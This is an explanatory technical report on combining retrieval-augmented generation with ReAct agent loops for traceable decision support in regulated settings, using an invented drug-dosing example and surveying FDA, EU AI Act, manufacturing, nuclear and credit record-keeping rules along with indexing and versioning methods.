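# Retrieval-Augmented Generation with ReAct Agent Loops for Traceable Decision Support in Regulated Settings

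## What retrieval, agent loops and traceable decision support are

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection when a question is asked, and a language model answers from them. In a ReAct loop (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model writes a reasoning step, calls a tool such as a search, reads the result, and repeats until it answers. Hospitals, insurers, law firms and public agencies combine the two for decisions that someone may later have to justify. The organisation approves the documents, the loop records what the model looked up, and a person makes the decision with that record available. Traceability means being able to follow the decision back to the passages, data, steps and people that produced it.

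### An invented example

In this invented example, a hospital pharmacist must decide whether to halve a patient's dose of a drug. The decision depends on kidney clearance, which measures how fast the kidneys clear a substance from the blood, in millilitres per minute (mL/min). When clearance is low, the drug builds up. Under the current guidance, staff halve the dose when clearance is below 45 mL/min, but the threshold in the withdrawn edition was 30. The patient's recorded clearance is 38 mL/min.

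The pharmacist should halve the dose because 38 is below 45. A system that retrieves the withdrawn edition instead compares 38 with 30 and recommends the full dose, twice the correct amount. It can support that answer with a real citation, because the withdrawn edition does state a threshold of 30. A colleague who checks only whether the citation is genuine will accept the answer.

### Why a language model alone is a poor adviser

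Suppose first that the pharmacist asks a language model the question without attaching any documents. The model can draw only on its training text, which ends at a cutoff date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June, so the training text ended about five months before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. If the current edition of the guidance came out after the cutoff, the training text can include only the earlier threshold of 30. The patient's value of 38 was never public, so it would be missing whatever the cutoff.

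Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field, why further training on the hospital's own material ("fine-tuning") is often a poor fix. Fine-tuning needs access to the model's internal weights, which the makers of closed models do not give out. Even with the weights, fine-tuning takes more work as the amount of data grows, and it degrades the model's existing abilities.

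Models also make things up. In autumn 2026 the best result for factual recall on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, was 68% of questions right, by Claude Fable 5.1. For an adviser, it matters whether a model answers the remaining questions wrongly or holds back. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals to answer. A different model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%, and the next lowest was 11%. These are good results for a deliberately hard test, from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of concepts that do not exist, links the problem to training that encourages models to answer even when uncertain. Invention is most common on rare subjects, which is a problem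 in medicine and law because they have many rare terms and users often lack the expertise to notice errors.

Tang and colleagues note that a model on its own also cannot point to the passage that supports its answer, even when the answer is right. If a user asks for a reference, the model generates one the same way it generates everything else, so the reference may not exist. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the non-profit Free Law Project, reports that by November 2026 the worldwide count of rulings dealing with such AI inventions had passed 2,000, with licensed lawyers involved in over 800 of them. The count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It is a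 minimum because, with a few exceptions, the database includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

RAG keeps facts in a collection that people can read and edit, rather than in the model. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often called chunks. An embedding model, which is a smaller neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The software stores these vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the software retrieves the passages whose vectors lie closest. It adds those passages to the prompt with the question, and the language model writes an answer from them.

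The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their collection was Wikipedia as of December 2018, in 21 million passages of 100 words each. For a question *x* and a passage *z*, with *q* and *d* standing for the networks that embed questions and passages, they scored relevance by the inner product of the two vectors:

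p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

They kept the top-scoring passages, computed how likely the model was to give answer *y* from each one, and added up the results in proportion to relevance:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the retrieved passages

A variant of the method could weight the passages differently for each word fragment. Most systems today skip the weighting and paste all the retrieved passages into the prompt.

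One of their experiments bears directly on the dosing case. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the same model questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?", using a Wikipedia index from each date. With the index from the matching year, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2016 index, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders. As Lewis and colleagues point out, this is useful because an organisation can update the system by replacing the documents, without retraining the model. But if a hospital leaves a withdrawn edition in its index, the system will quite reliably answer from it.

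A model that uses retrieval can still answer from memory. On one set of questions, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of those whose answers appeared in none of the retrieved passages. That helps on a quiz, but a pharmacist would get an answer that may be right with no source to check it against. Models can also still hallucinate when they use retrieval. Legal research tools that use RAG did so at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

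### How a ReAct loop works

The pipeline above searches once, using the user's own words. Many questions need more than one search, because what to look up second depends on what the first search found. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed a format for this and tested it on Wikipedia questions, a text game and a shopping site. The model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is free text, such as a plan or a conclusion from the last result. It changes nothing in the outside world, but it is added to the text the model reads before its next step, and so influences that step. An action is a command to a tool, and an observation is whatever the tool returns.

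The agent could take three actions on the Wikipedia questions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a named article, or five similar names if the article didn't exist. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, like the find function in a browser. "Finish" ended the run with an answer.

A language model can produce only text, so it does not run these commands itself. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how the model writes out a call with its parameters, the surrounding software executes the call, and the result can go into the model's next prompt. This matters greatly for regulated work because every search passes through ordinary software, which can log it.

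Yao and colleagues argue that the ReAct format makes a system easier to trust because a person can tell outside facts from those the model produced, and can read the thoughts to understand why the model acted as it did. The observations do reliably identify outside facts, since they record what the tools returned. The thoughts deserve more caution because they are also text from the model and may not match the process that produced the answer.

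### When search becomes a tool in the loop

A system combines RAG with ReAct by making document search one of the loop's tools. In the dosing case, the model might first write that it needs the patient's kidney clearance, then call the records system, which returns 38. It then searches the guidance for the drug and retrieves a passage that gives a threshold of 30, under a header that marks the edition as withdrawn. The model writes that it needs the current edition, searches again, and finds a threshold of 45. Because 38 is below 45, it recommends halving the dose.

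This arrangement is usually called agentic RAG, meaning RAG in which the model decides whether to retrieve, what to retrieve and how often. Its simplest form is a ReAct loop with a search tool. In a fixed pipeline, by contrast, the programmer sets the order of the steps. Those steps may include rewriting the question before the search, or reranking, a second and slower scoring of the retrieved passages that puts the most relevant first. In the simplest pipeline, as Weber notes, the language model plays no part in retrieval and only formulates an answer from the material it receives.

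Tang and colleagues judge whether a system is agentic by who decides its control flow, the designer in advance or the model during the run. They treat this as a matter of degree, so a model that decides only whether to search already has a little of the control. They rightly reject repeated searching as the test, because a programmer can write a fixed pipeline that searches three times for every question.

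*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a paper that sets out to systematise the field, draws a sharper boundary by listing four necessary properties. The system must run in a feedback loop, write its queries during the run in light of what it has found, call the retriever as an explicit tool, and keep a working memory throughout. The paper describes the loop as a sequential decision process. At step *t* the model chooses an action based on its memory M_t, which initially holds only the user's question. If the action is a search, the software adds the result to form M_{t+1}; if it is a reasoning step, the software adds the conclusion. The loop ends when the model chooses to stop or reaches a step limit, and the model writes its answer from the final memory. The formalism is heavier than most builders will need, but it shows that everything that could have shaped the answer, apart from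 what the model absorbed in training, passed through that memory, which an organisation can store.

An agent loop does not guarantee a right answer. The run above succeeded because the passage's header marked it as withdrawn. Without that header, the model would have had a plausible threshold from a real document, and nothing would have prompted it to search again. *AI Insights* (2026), the UK government's guidance on agentic RAG, predicts that plain pipelines will remain in use because they are simple, fast and cheaper to run.

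### Decision support and three kinds of traceability

In decision support, the system supplies information or a recommendation and a person decides, whereas in an automated decision the system's output takes effect without a person deciding. The same software can do either, whatever the product is called. It provides decision support if it shows the recommendation on the pharmacist's screen beside the two numbers and the passage, and the pharmacist then sets the dose. It makes an automated decision if it writes the new dose into the prescription itself.

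Real systems fall at various points in between. Weber surveyed 22 of them and found that "copilot" generally refers to software in which the user confirms each step, while "agent" tends to refer to software in which the AI plans and carries out several steps and the user sees only the outcome. Some automated workflows stop for human inspection every time, while others stop only when a case is critical or the system's confidence is low. Where a person comes in this sequence affects which legal duties apply and how much that person can realistically check.

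What the person needs for the check is traceability, and the word covers three different things.

Traceability to the source means that a reader can get from a statement to the passage behind it, in the right edition. RAG makes this possible because its collection consists of ordinary text, but a working link is not enough. Hicks sorts several mistakes in AI-written legal work by what catches them. A lookup tool catches a case that does not exist, but only a careful read catches a real case that does not support the point. To catch a real case that a later court has set aside, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks whether decisions still stand. The pharmacist's wrong answer is of this last sort. The old guidance exists and supports the full dose at a clearance of 38, so only a check on the edition's status would catch the mistake.

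Traceability through the steps means that someone can reconstruct which queries the model wrote, with which parameters and in what order, and what came back. *AI Insights* recommends passing an "audit object", a running record, among all the functions, tools and agents so that each adds an entry. In the dosing case, the record would show whether the search never returned the current edition, or returned it and the model used the old one anyway. The final answer is the same in both cases, but the first calls for a repair to the index or the search, and the second for a repair to the model or its instructions.

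Traceability to the responsible person means that the record names who made the decision and who is responsible for the parts it relied on. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge sanctioned the lawyers who filed the brief, even though a chatbot had invented cases it cited. For the hospital, the record would name the pharmacist who accepted the dose and whoever was responsible for removing the withdrawn edition from the collection.

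## Establishing what the record must show

A hospital that builds such a system should first find out what an inspector, a court or a patient can later demand to see. The main rules come from medicine, medicine manufacturing, nuclear power and lending, and from the EU's AI Act, which applies across sectors. These rules require a lot, and RAG and the ReAct loop supply only part of it. As of December 2026, none of the rules requires an AI system to cite a source for each statement or an organisation to keep the model's reasoning steps.

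Among these texts, statutes and regulations are binding. Guidance describes how a regulator interprets the law, and an organisation can usually comply with the law in other ways.

### Showing the basis of a recommendation

The rule closest to the pharmacist's case is in US medical device law. Software that supports diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, unless it meets four criteria that Congress added to the law in December 2016. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as test results and clinical guidelines, and must support or give recommendations to a health care professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

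FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of these criteria. FDA issued this final guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January. FDA's transcript of a March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), confirms that the criteria themselves did not change.

The fourth criterion matters most for the record. FDA recommends that developers identify the sources behind a recommendation, such as by giving the date or version of a clinical guideline. The software should also show the patient data it used, any expected data that were missing, and how the patient's data matched the guideline's criteria. For software that advises on prescription drugs, FDA also says developers should keep the information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to reach the current version. In the dosing case, the screen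 would show the clearance of 38, the threshold of 45 and the edition containing that threshold. If the system had used the withdrawn edition, the pharmacist would see an old date beside the threshold of 30 and might catch the mistake.

Under FDA's guidance, software that gives a single specific instruction, such as "halve the dose", fails the third criterion. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The same dosing tool could therefore be exempt in a clinic but regulated as a device in a resuscitation room. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support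 (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA still has not explained when a decision is time-critical.

The choice of search tool can also affect whether the software stays exempt. In one of FDA's examples, software loses its exemption because it uses information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. That risk is far higher for a loop that can search the open web than for one limited to an approved collection. FDA also recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available, so the full log of a run should be behind a link rather than on the pharmacist's main screen.

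A hospital that rents a closed model will probably find it hardest to meet the recommendation for a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they relied on. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance leaves out, although FDA names AI techniques as an example of a method developers should describe.

US credit law gives the affected person a more direct claim. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to request them, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a low score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation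 B concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not these notices.

This rule comes closer than the others here to requiring a faithful explanation. A lender therefore needs a record of the factors that determined the outcome, and cannot safely copy its reasons from the thoughts in a ReAct loop. That record is much easier to produce if a fixed rule or scoring model decides the application and the language model only looks up the relevant policy.

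### Logging what the system did

The AI Act contains the broadest logging duty, but the duty does not apply yet. It covers "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as assessing creditworthiness, pricing health insurance, deciding on public benefits and managing the safety of electricity supply. Annex I covers products that other EU laws already regulate for safety, including many medical devices, and would normally cover a dosing tool. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as shown above the legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

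Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) monitor it after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor it in operation. The article lists the minimum that logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

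A hospital therefore has to work out for itself which events matter. *Record-Keeping*, appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to the article, recommends logging each use of the model with its metadata and giving every version of the training and reference data a unique identifier. In a RAG system, the reference data would include the index. With both kinds of record, the hospital could find every dosing answer the system gave while the withdrawn edition was still searchable.

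A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Replacing one edition of the guidance with the next is routine, so the provider should describe such updates in that assessment.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for anything that may end in a dispute. US lenders, for example, must generally keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limits, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions must also describe the system's means of explaining its output,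 but only "where applicable", so the article does not oblige a provider to build any.

Article 86 gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to Annex III systems, so someone refused a public benefit could use it, but a patient whose dose came from an Annex I medical device could not.

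In the US, medicine manufacturers must follow 21 CFR Part 11, a 1997 regulation that covers electronic records required by other FDA rules. They must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of operators' entries and actions that create, change or delete such a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

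A search that only helps an employee find a procedure may not create a Part 11 record, but a production instruction that a model drafts and an employee approves does. The audit-trail rule refers to operators, so a manufacturer should decide how the trail will attribute a model's entries before letting the model write to such a record. Bioprocess Online (2025) reported that FDA was revising its Part 11 material but had issued nothing by August 2025.

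The EU counterpart is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), guidance on computerised systems under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. Under this guidance, manufacturers should consider, based on risk, whether to build in an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions, and should document the reason for each change or deletion. In July 2025 the regulators published a 19-page draft to replace the five-page 2011 version.

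### Two texts that leave language models out

Along with the new Annex 11, the regulators published a draft on AI, *Annex 22* of PIC/S (an international scheme of medicine inspectorates). The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Adding retrieval does not change this, because a language model still writes the answer. Manufacturers may use language models in non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs suit the purpose.

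The final text may not keep the exclusion. Meeting notes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) record about 1,300 comments on the draft and an industry request to allow language models in critical work under a risk-based framework. The agency then held a workshop on possible safeguards on 30 June and 1 July. The event page, *Good manufacturing practice* (EMA, 2026), lists questions for experts, including whether current guardrails provide enough auditability and traceability, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of safeguards.

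Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. Until a final version appears, a manufacturer would be unwise to build a critical process around a ReAct loop. Drapeau also notes that the draft never uses the word "agent", but a loop that runs on a language model still falls under the exclusion.

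US bank regulators have also left out language models, with quite different consequences. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from faulty or misused models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the replacement. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents that the agencies withdrew, including the 2011 guidance, widely known by its Federal Reserve name, SR 11-7. A vendor that still advertises compliance with SR 11-7 is referring to guidance that no longer applies.

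The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, 2026). Banks may still use these systems, but they have to work out the controls themselves. The agencies plan a separate request for information on AI, and the current guidance is explicitly non-enforceable on its own terms (Leung, *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, 2026). The guidance still applies to other kinds of AI (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). If a ReAct loop calls a conventional credit-scoring model as a tool, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the loop. Regulation B applies to the lender's decision whether or not the guidance covers the system.

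### Naming the person who answers for the result

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems, neither article requires a person to approve every answer. The postponed start dates apply to both articles.

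FDA has already acted against a company for missing review of AI-generated documents, under a regulation that isn't specific to AI. On 2 April, it sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a Michigan drug maker. According to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* (2026), the company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records, and it apparently used these without further review. As Drapeau notes, FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting such documents. The company has since stopped making drugs. Despite the title of *Use of AI Agents*, the letter was not FDA's first about AI. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that earlier letters concerned whether AI products were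 themselves medical devices.

Signatures alone would not have protected a manufacturer that the consultant Sachin Bhandari advised and describes in Pharmaceutical Online. The company used an AI tool to classify the risk of manufacturing deviations, and a quality team approved each result. At one site, the tool rated every deviation low or medium, although some should have been rated high. Its training data came from a sterile plant, while this site did packaging. Every approval had looked reasonable, and the team noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of results.

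Under the Annex 22 draft, a manufacturer that has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should describe that person's responsibility, monitor their performance and keep records of the review. Bhandari's case is a good argument for storing reviews in a form that staff can compare across sites and months, because a folder of individually signed documents would have been little help.

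Nuclear plants have some of the most detailed requirements about people and documents. Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality assurance rule, applies to activities that affect the safety functions of a plant's structures, systems and components. Records of inspections and tests must identify the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable, and what staff did about any deficiency. Authorised staff must approve documents and any changes, and the plant must ensure that workers use the approved documents where they do the work.

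This second requirement matters for RAG because once workers look up procedures through a search assistant, its index becomes one of their sources of instructions, and the plant needs to control it like any other set of copies. The rule has no provisions on AI. A presidential order of May 2025 instructed the Commission to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, so a plant should check the current wording before it designs its records.

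### From legal demand to system item

The table shows what each demand means for a builder. The last column assumes a loop whose software logs every search and result. The organisation has to add much of what the rules require, because neither the retrieval nor the loop provides it.

| What someone can demand | Rule and status in December 2026 | What to store or display | Does RAG or the loop supply it? |
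|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician can review the basis of a recommendation | US device law, in force; FDA guidance final since January 2026, non-binding | Passage with its date or version; patient data used or missing; how the data match the rule | Partly: RAG supplies the passage and the loop logs the data it fetched. Someone must add edition details to the index |
| Specific reasons for refusing credit | Regulation B, in force | Factors the lender actually considered; the notice it sent | No: the lender's decision process must supply the factors |
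| Automatic logs | AI Act, Article 12; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring, such as inputs, errors, and model and index versions | Partly: the loop logs searches and results. Version changes need their own log |
| Logs kept for at least six months | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26; same dates | Stored logs with a deletion date | No: a retention policy |
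| Instructions for the organisation using the system | AI Act, Article 13; same dates | Accuracy, limits, oversight measures, how to read the logs | No: the provider writes them |
| Human oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; same dates | Controls to override and stop; names and training of overseers | No: interface design and staffing |
| Audit trail and signatures in medicine manufacturing | 21 CFR Part 11, in force; EU Annex 11, guidance of 2011 with a draft revision | Who changed what and when, with earlier entries intact; the signer's name and purpose | No: the record system |
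| Quality unit approval of specifications and procedures | 21 CFR 211.22, in force | The draft, the reviewer's changes, the approval or rejection | No: the quality unit |
| No language models in critical medicine manufacturing | EU Annex 22, draft | Intended use; the reviewer's duties and performance | No: it restricts where either may run |
| Nuclear quality records | 10 CFR 50 Appendix B; Commission's rules under revision | Approved edition of each procedure; inspector, result, acceptability, action taken | Partly: RAG can show the edition if the plant controls the index |
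| Model risk controls for generative or agentic AI at US banks | Outside the guidance of April 2026 | No item set by the guidance | Not applicable |

### Where claims go further than the law

Some vendors present their own features as legal requirements. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* presents the company's product as the way to meet the article. The product logs every inference step in immutable traces, with hash chains and signatures for checking their integrity. A hospital may have good reasons to want tamper-evident logs, but Article 12 does not require logs to be immutable or to cover every inference step.

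*Record-Keeping*, unfinished compliance documentation from the company Bauer Group, wrongly applies the minimum logging list for biometric identification to all high-risk systems. The mistake is especially easy to make with RAG because the list includes a "reference database", which in the article means something like a watchlist of faces but sounds like a document index.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions is insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over roles or to oversight that nobody exercised, which a log of system events would miss. The argument is sensible as a view of good practice, and the Purolea case supports it, but it is a strained reading of Article 12. That article gives no list of required log contents for most systems, and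 the Act deals with human oversight mainly in Articles 14 and 26.

Claims about reasoning traces need the most care, since Drapeau also warns that a model's explanation is not automatically a faithful trace. An organisation can still keep the thoughts from a ReAct loop to help engineers find faults, but it should label them as model output and not present them to an inspector as the reasons for a decision.

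## Preparing the approved sources and the search over them

The threshold the pharmacist sees, 45 or 30, depends mostly on work the hospital does before anyone asks a question. Staff choose the documents, extract their text, split it into passages, label each passage with its edition and dates, and build the index. Mistakes at these steps are hard to notice later, as the genuine citation to the withdrawn edition showed.

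### Choosing the documents

It is sensible to start with the decision and the documents that have authority over it. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) describe a drone safety assistant they built at Zurich University of Applied Sciences. They used only the parts of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's drone material that cover operational risk assessment, and left out unrelated certification content.

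How narrow the collection should be depends on how much harm a missing document could do. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026), a review of specialist search, cites surveys in which legal searchers cared more about precision (few irrelevant results) and medical searchers more about recall (few missed documents). A missed study can lead to a wrong conclusion about a treatment, so a hospital has some reason to include borderline documents and rely on filters to keep them out of answers where they don't belong.

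### Extracting text and tables

Dosing thresholds are often in tables, where extraction from PDFs tends to go wrong. *ParseBench* (2026), a benchmark of extraction tools, notes that before reading any cells, the software must find the table, separate it from the surrounding text and decide whether neighbouring tables belong together. In one case from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a tool dropped the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a page of company ratings but kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores, and a reader would not be able to tell from the output that anything was missing.

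*ParseBench* scores tables by treating each row as a record and checking every value against its column header. A hospital can do the same by hand on a sample of its own tables. If the headers have shifted by one column, the number 45 may be extracted correctly but attached to the wrong drug.

Immordino and colleagues found that generic extraction often lost the links between table cells and footnotes. They gave an image of each table to ChatGPT 5.2, which wrote a title, a prose explanation, a summary and keywords. They then split the tables by hand and linked them to the surrounding sections. This makes tables much easier to search, but the explanation is in the model's words rather than the regulator's, so someone should compare it with the original, and the citation should open the original page.

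### Splitting along legal units

The simplest way to split a document is into windows of equal length that overlap slightly, so a sentence cut off in one window may appear whole in the next. Regulations have better places to split, because their drafters have already grouped conditions with their consequences.

*Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) compared 21 ways of splitting and indexing the German Civil Code. It used 525 questions from laypeople and measured the share of relevant sections that appeared among the first ten sections returned. Splitting by subsection scored 0.47 and by section 0.46, a difference too small to matter. Equal-sized windows and boundaries chosen by a language model scored lowest. The model-chosen boundaries also took over nine hours to build, compared with 51 seconds for splitting by section.

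In one of their examples, Section 112 lets a minor with the right authorisation make any contract that their business requires, and the next sentence exempts transactions that need a family court's approval. The language model put a boundary between the two sentences, so a search could return the rule without its exception. The equivalent mistake in the dosing guidance would be to separate "halve the dose below 45" from a sentence about patients on dialysis.

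Even the best method missed more than half of the relevant sections, so splitting the text is not enough to make a search reliable. A pharmacist who uses the guidance's own terms would probably get better results, because the questions were in everyday language.

A passage can also lose its meaning when it is separated from the rest of its document. Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026), in *StrucChunk*, put a path such as "CrPC 1973 > Chapter XII > Section 167" at the start of each passage before embedding it. This helps when two chapters contain nearly identical provisions with different scope. On 501 questions about India's criminal procedure code, their full method raised the share of questions with a correct section in the first five results from 0.557 to 0.804, and they attribute 88% of the gain to the splitting method. They also added the text of cross-referenced provisions, which gave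 a further 2.3% on Thai questions that depend on such references. They tested only retrieval, so it is unknown how much these gains improve the final answers.

### Recording editions and retiring old ones

Embeddings are bad at telling editions apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days": both versions are almost equally similar to any question about the deadline. The two editions of the dosing guidance have exactly this problem. Each passage therefore needs metadata, which are labels that ordinary software can filter on. For the current dosing passage, they might look like this:

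| Field | Invented entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Edition and status | 5th edition, current | Keeps the withdrawn 4th edition out of searches about today's dose |
| In force | From 1 March 2026, no end date | Finds the right edition for a past date |
| Applies | From 1 March 2026 | Separates rules that exist from rules that already bind |
| Added to the index | 10 March 2026 | Shows which edition the system could have found on a given day |
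| Jurisdiction and scope | National; adult patients | Excludes other countries' rules and children's doses |
| Place in the document | Chapter 4 > Kidney function > Recommendation 4.2 | Gives the passage its context |
| Page | 61 | Lets the pharmacist open the original |

"In force" and "applies" have separate entries because a law can enter the legal order on one date and take effect on another. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that the European Legislation Identifier, a standard for labelling laws, separates them for this reason. The AI Act, for example, is in force, but its high-risk duties do not yet apply.

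*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested version labels on software documentation. On 20 questions about a specific version, plain RAG answered 55% correctly, while a system that filters by version answered all of them correctly. That is a small test in an easy domain, where the question usually names the version.

The withdrawn edition is worth keeping, even though today's dose can be checked without it, because a patient may sue over a dose given two years ago. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) explains that a court may judge a doctor's negligence by the medical knowledge at the time of treatment, so a system with only the newest sources would reach an unrealistic conclusion.

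Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested how deleting superseded versions of French tax law from the index affects answers. They collected 32,436 versions of tax articles with start and end dates, then asked 209 questions about the rules on particular dates. With only current versions in the index, models gave the right article and value 2.7% of the time on average. With all versions and a search that took account of the date, they reached 98.3%. The first figure is low partly because Cymbler and colleagues selected questions that the current text cannot answer. The second is more informative because it suggests that a system with the versions and dates in its index can nearly always pick the right version, at least for questions that state a date and usually the article number too.

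A hospital should therefore retire an old edition by changing its status, and make current editions the default for new decisions. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a suitable tool. A model gives it a provision and a date, and it returns the versions valid on that date. If the model adds a second date, the tool returns what the database would have shown at that time. In the invented example, the new edition took effect on 1 March but staff loaded it on 10 March. Setting the second date to 5 March would show why the system still gave a threshold of 30 that day.

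The date filter still needs the right date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, built two systems that extract the date of the events from a question and search only the German law in force on that date. Both substantially improved answers in a test of 312 questions, whereas web search gave unstable results and tended to favour newer law. The date of the events is usually the right one, but *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) lists exceptions, such as newer provisions that apply to earlier events because they better protect the parties. The screen should show which date the filter used and let the user change it.

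*ARCagent* (2026) argues for the opposite default, that a system must represent all coexisting and superseded versions so that it can flag conflicts. The paper covers ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), on which medical guidelines contradict each other. Its argument is convincing for guidelines that are in force at the same time, but less convincing for a withdrawn dose threshold, which a pharmacist should never see presented as if it were still current.

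### Combining keyword and embedding search

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula is BM25:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L) ], summed over the words t in question Q

Here f(t, D) is how often word t appears in passage D, |D| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, so a drug's name counts for far more than "dose". The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops mattering, and b controls how much the formula penalises long passages. With k₁ at 1.2, a common setting, ten mentions of a word in a passage of average length count only about twice as much as one.

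Embedding search compares the directions of two vectors, q for the question and d for the passage, by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

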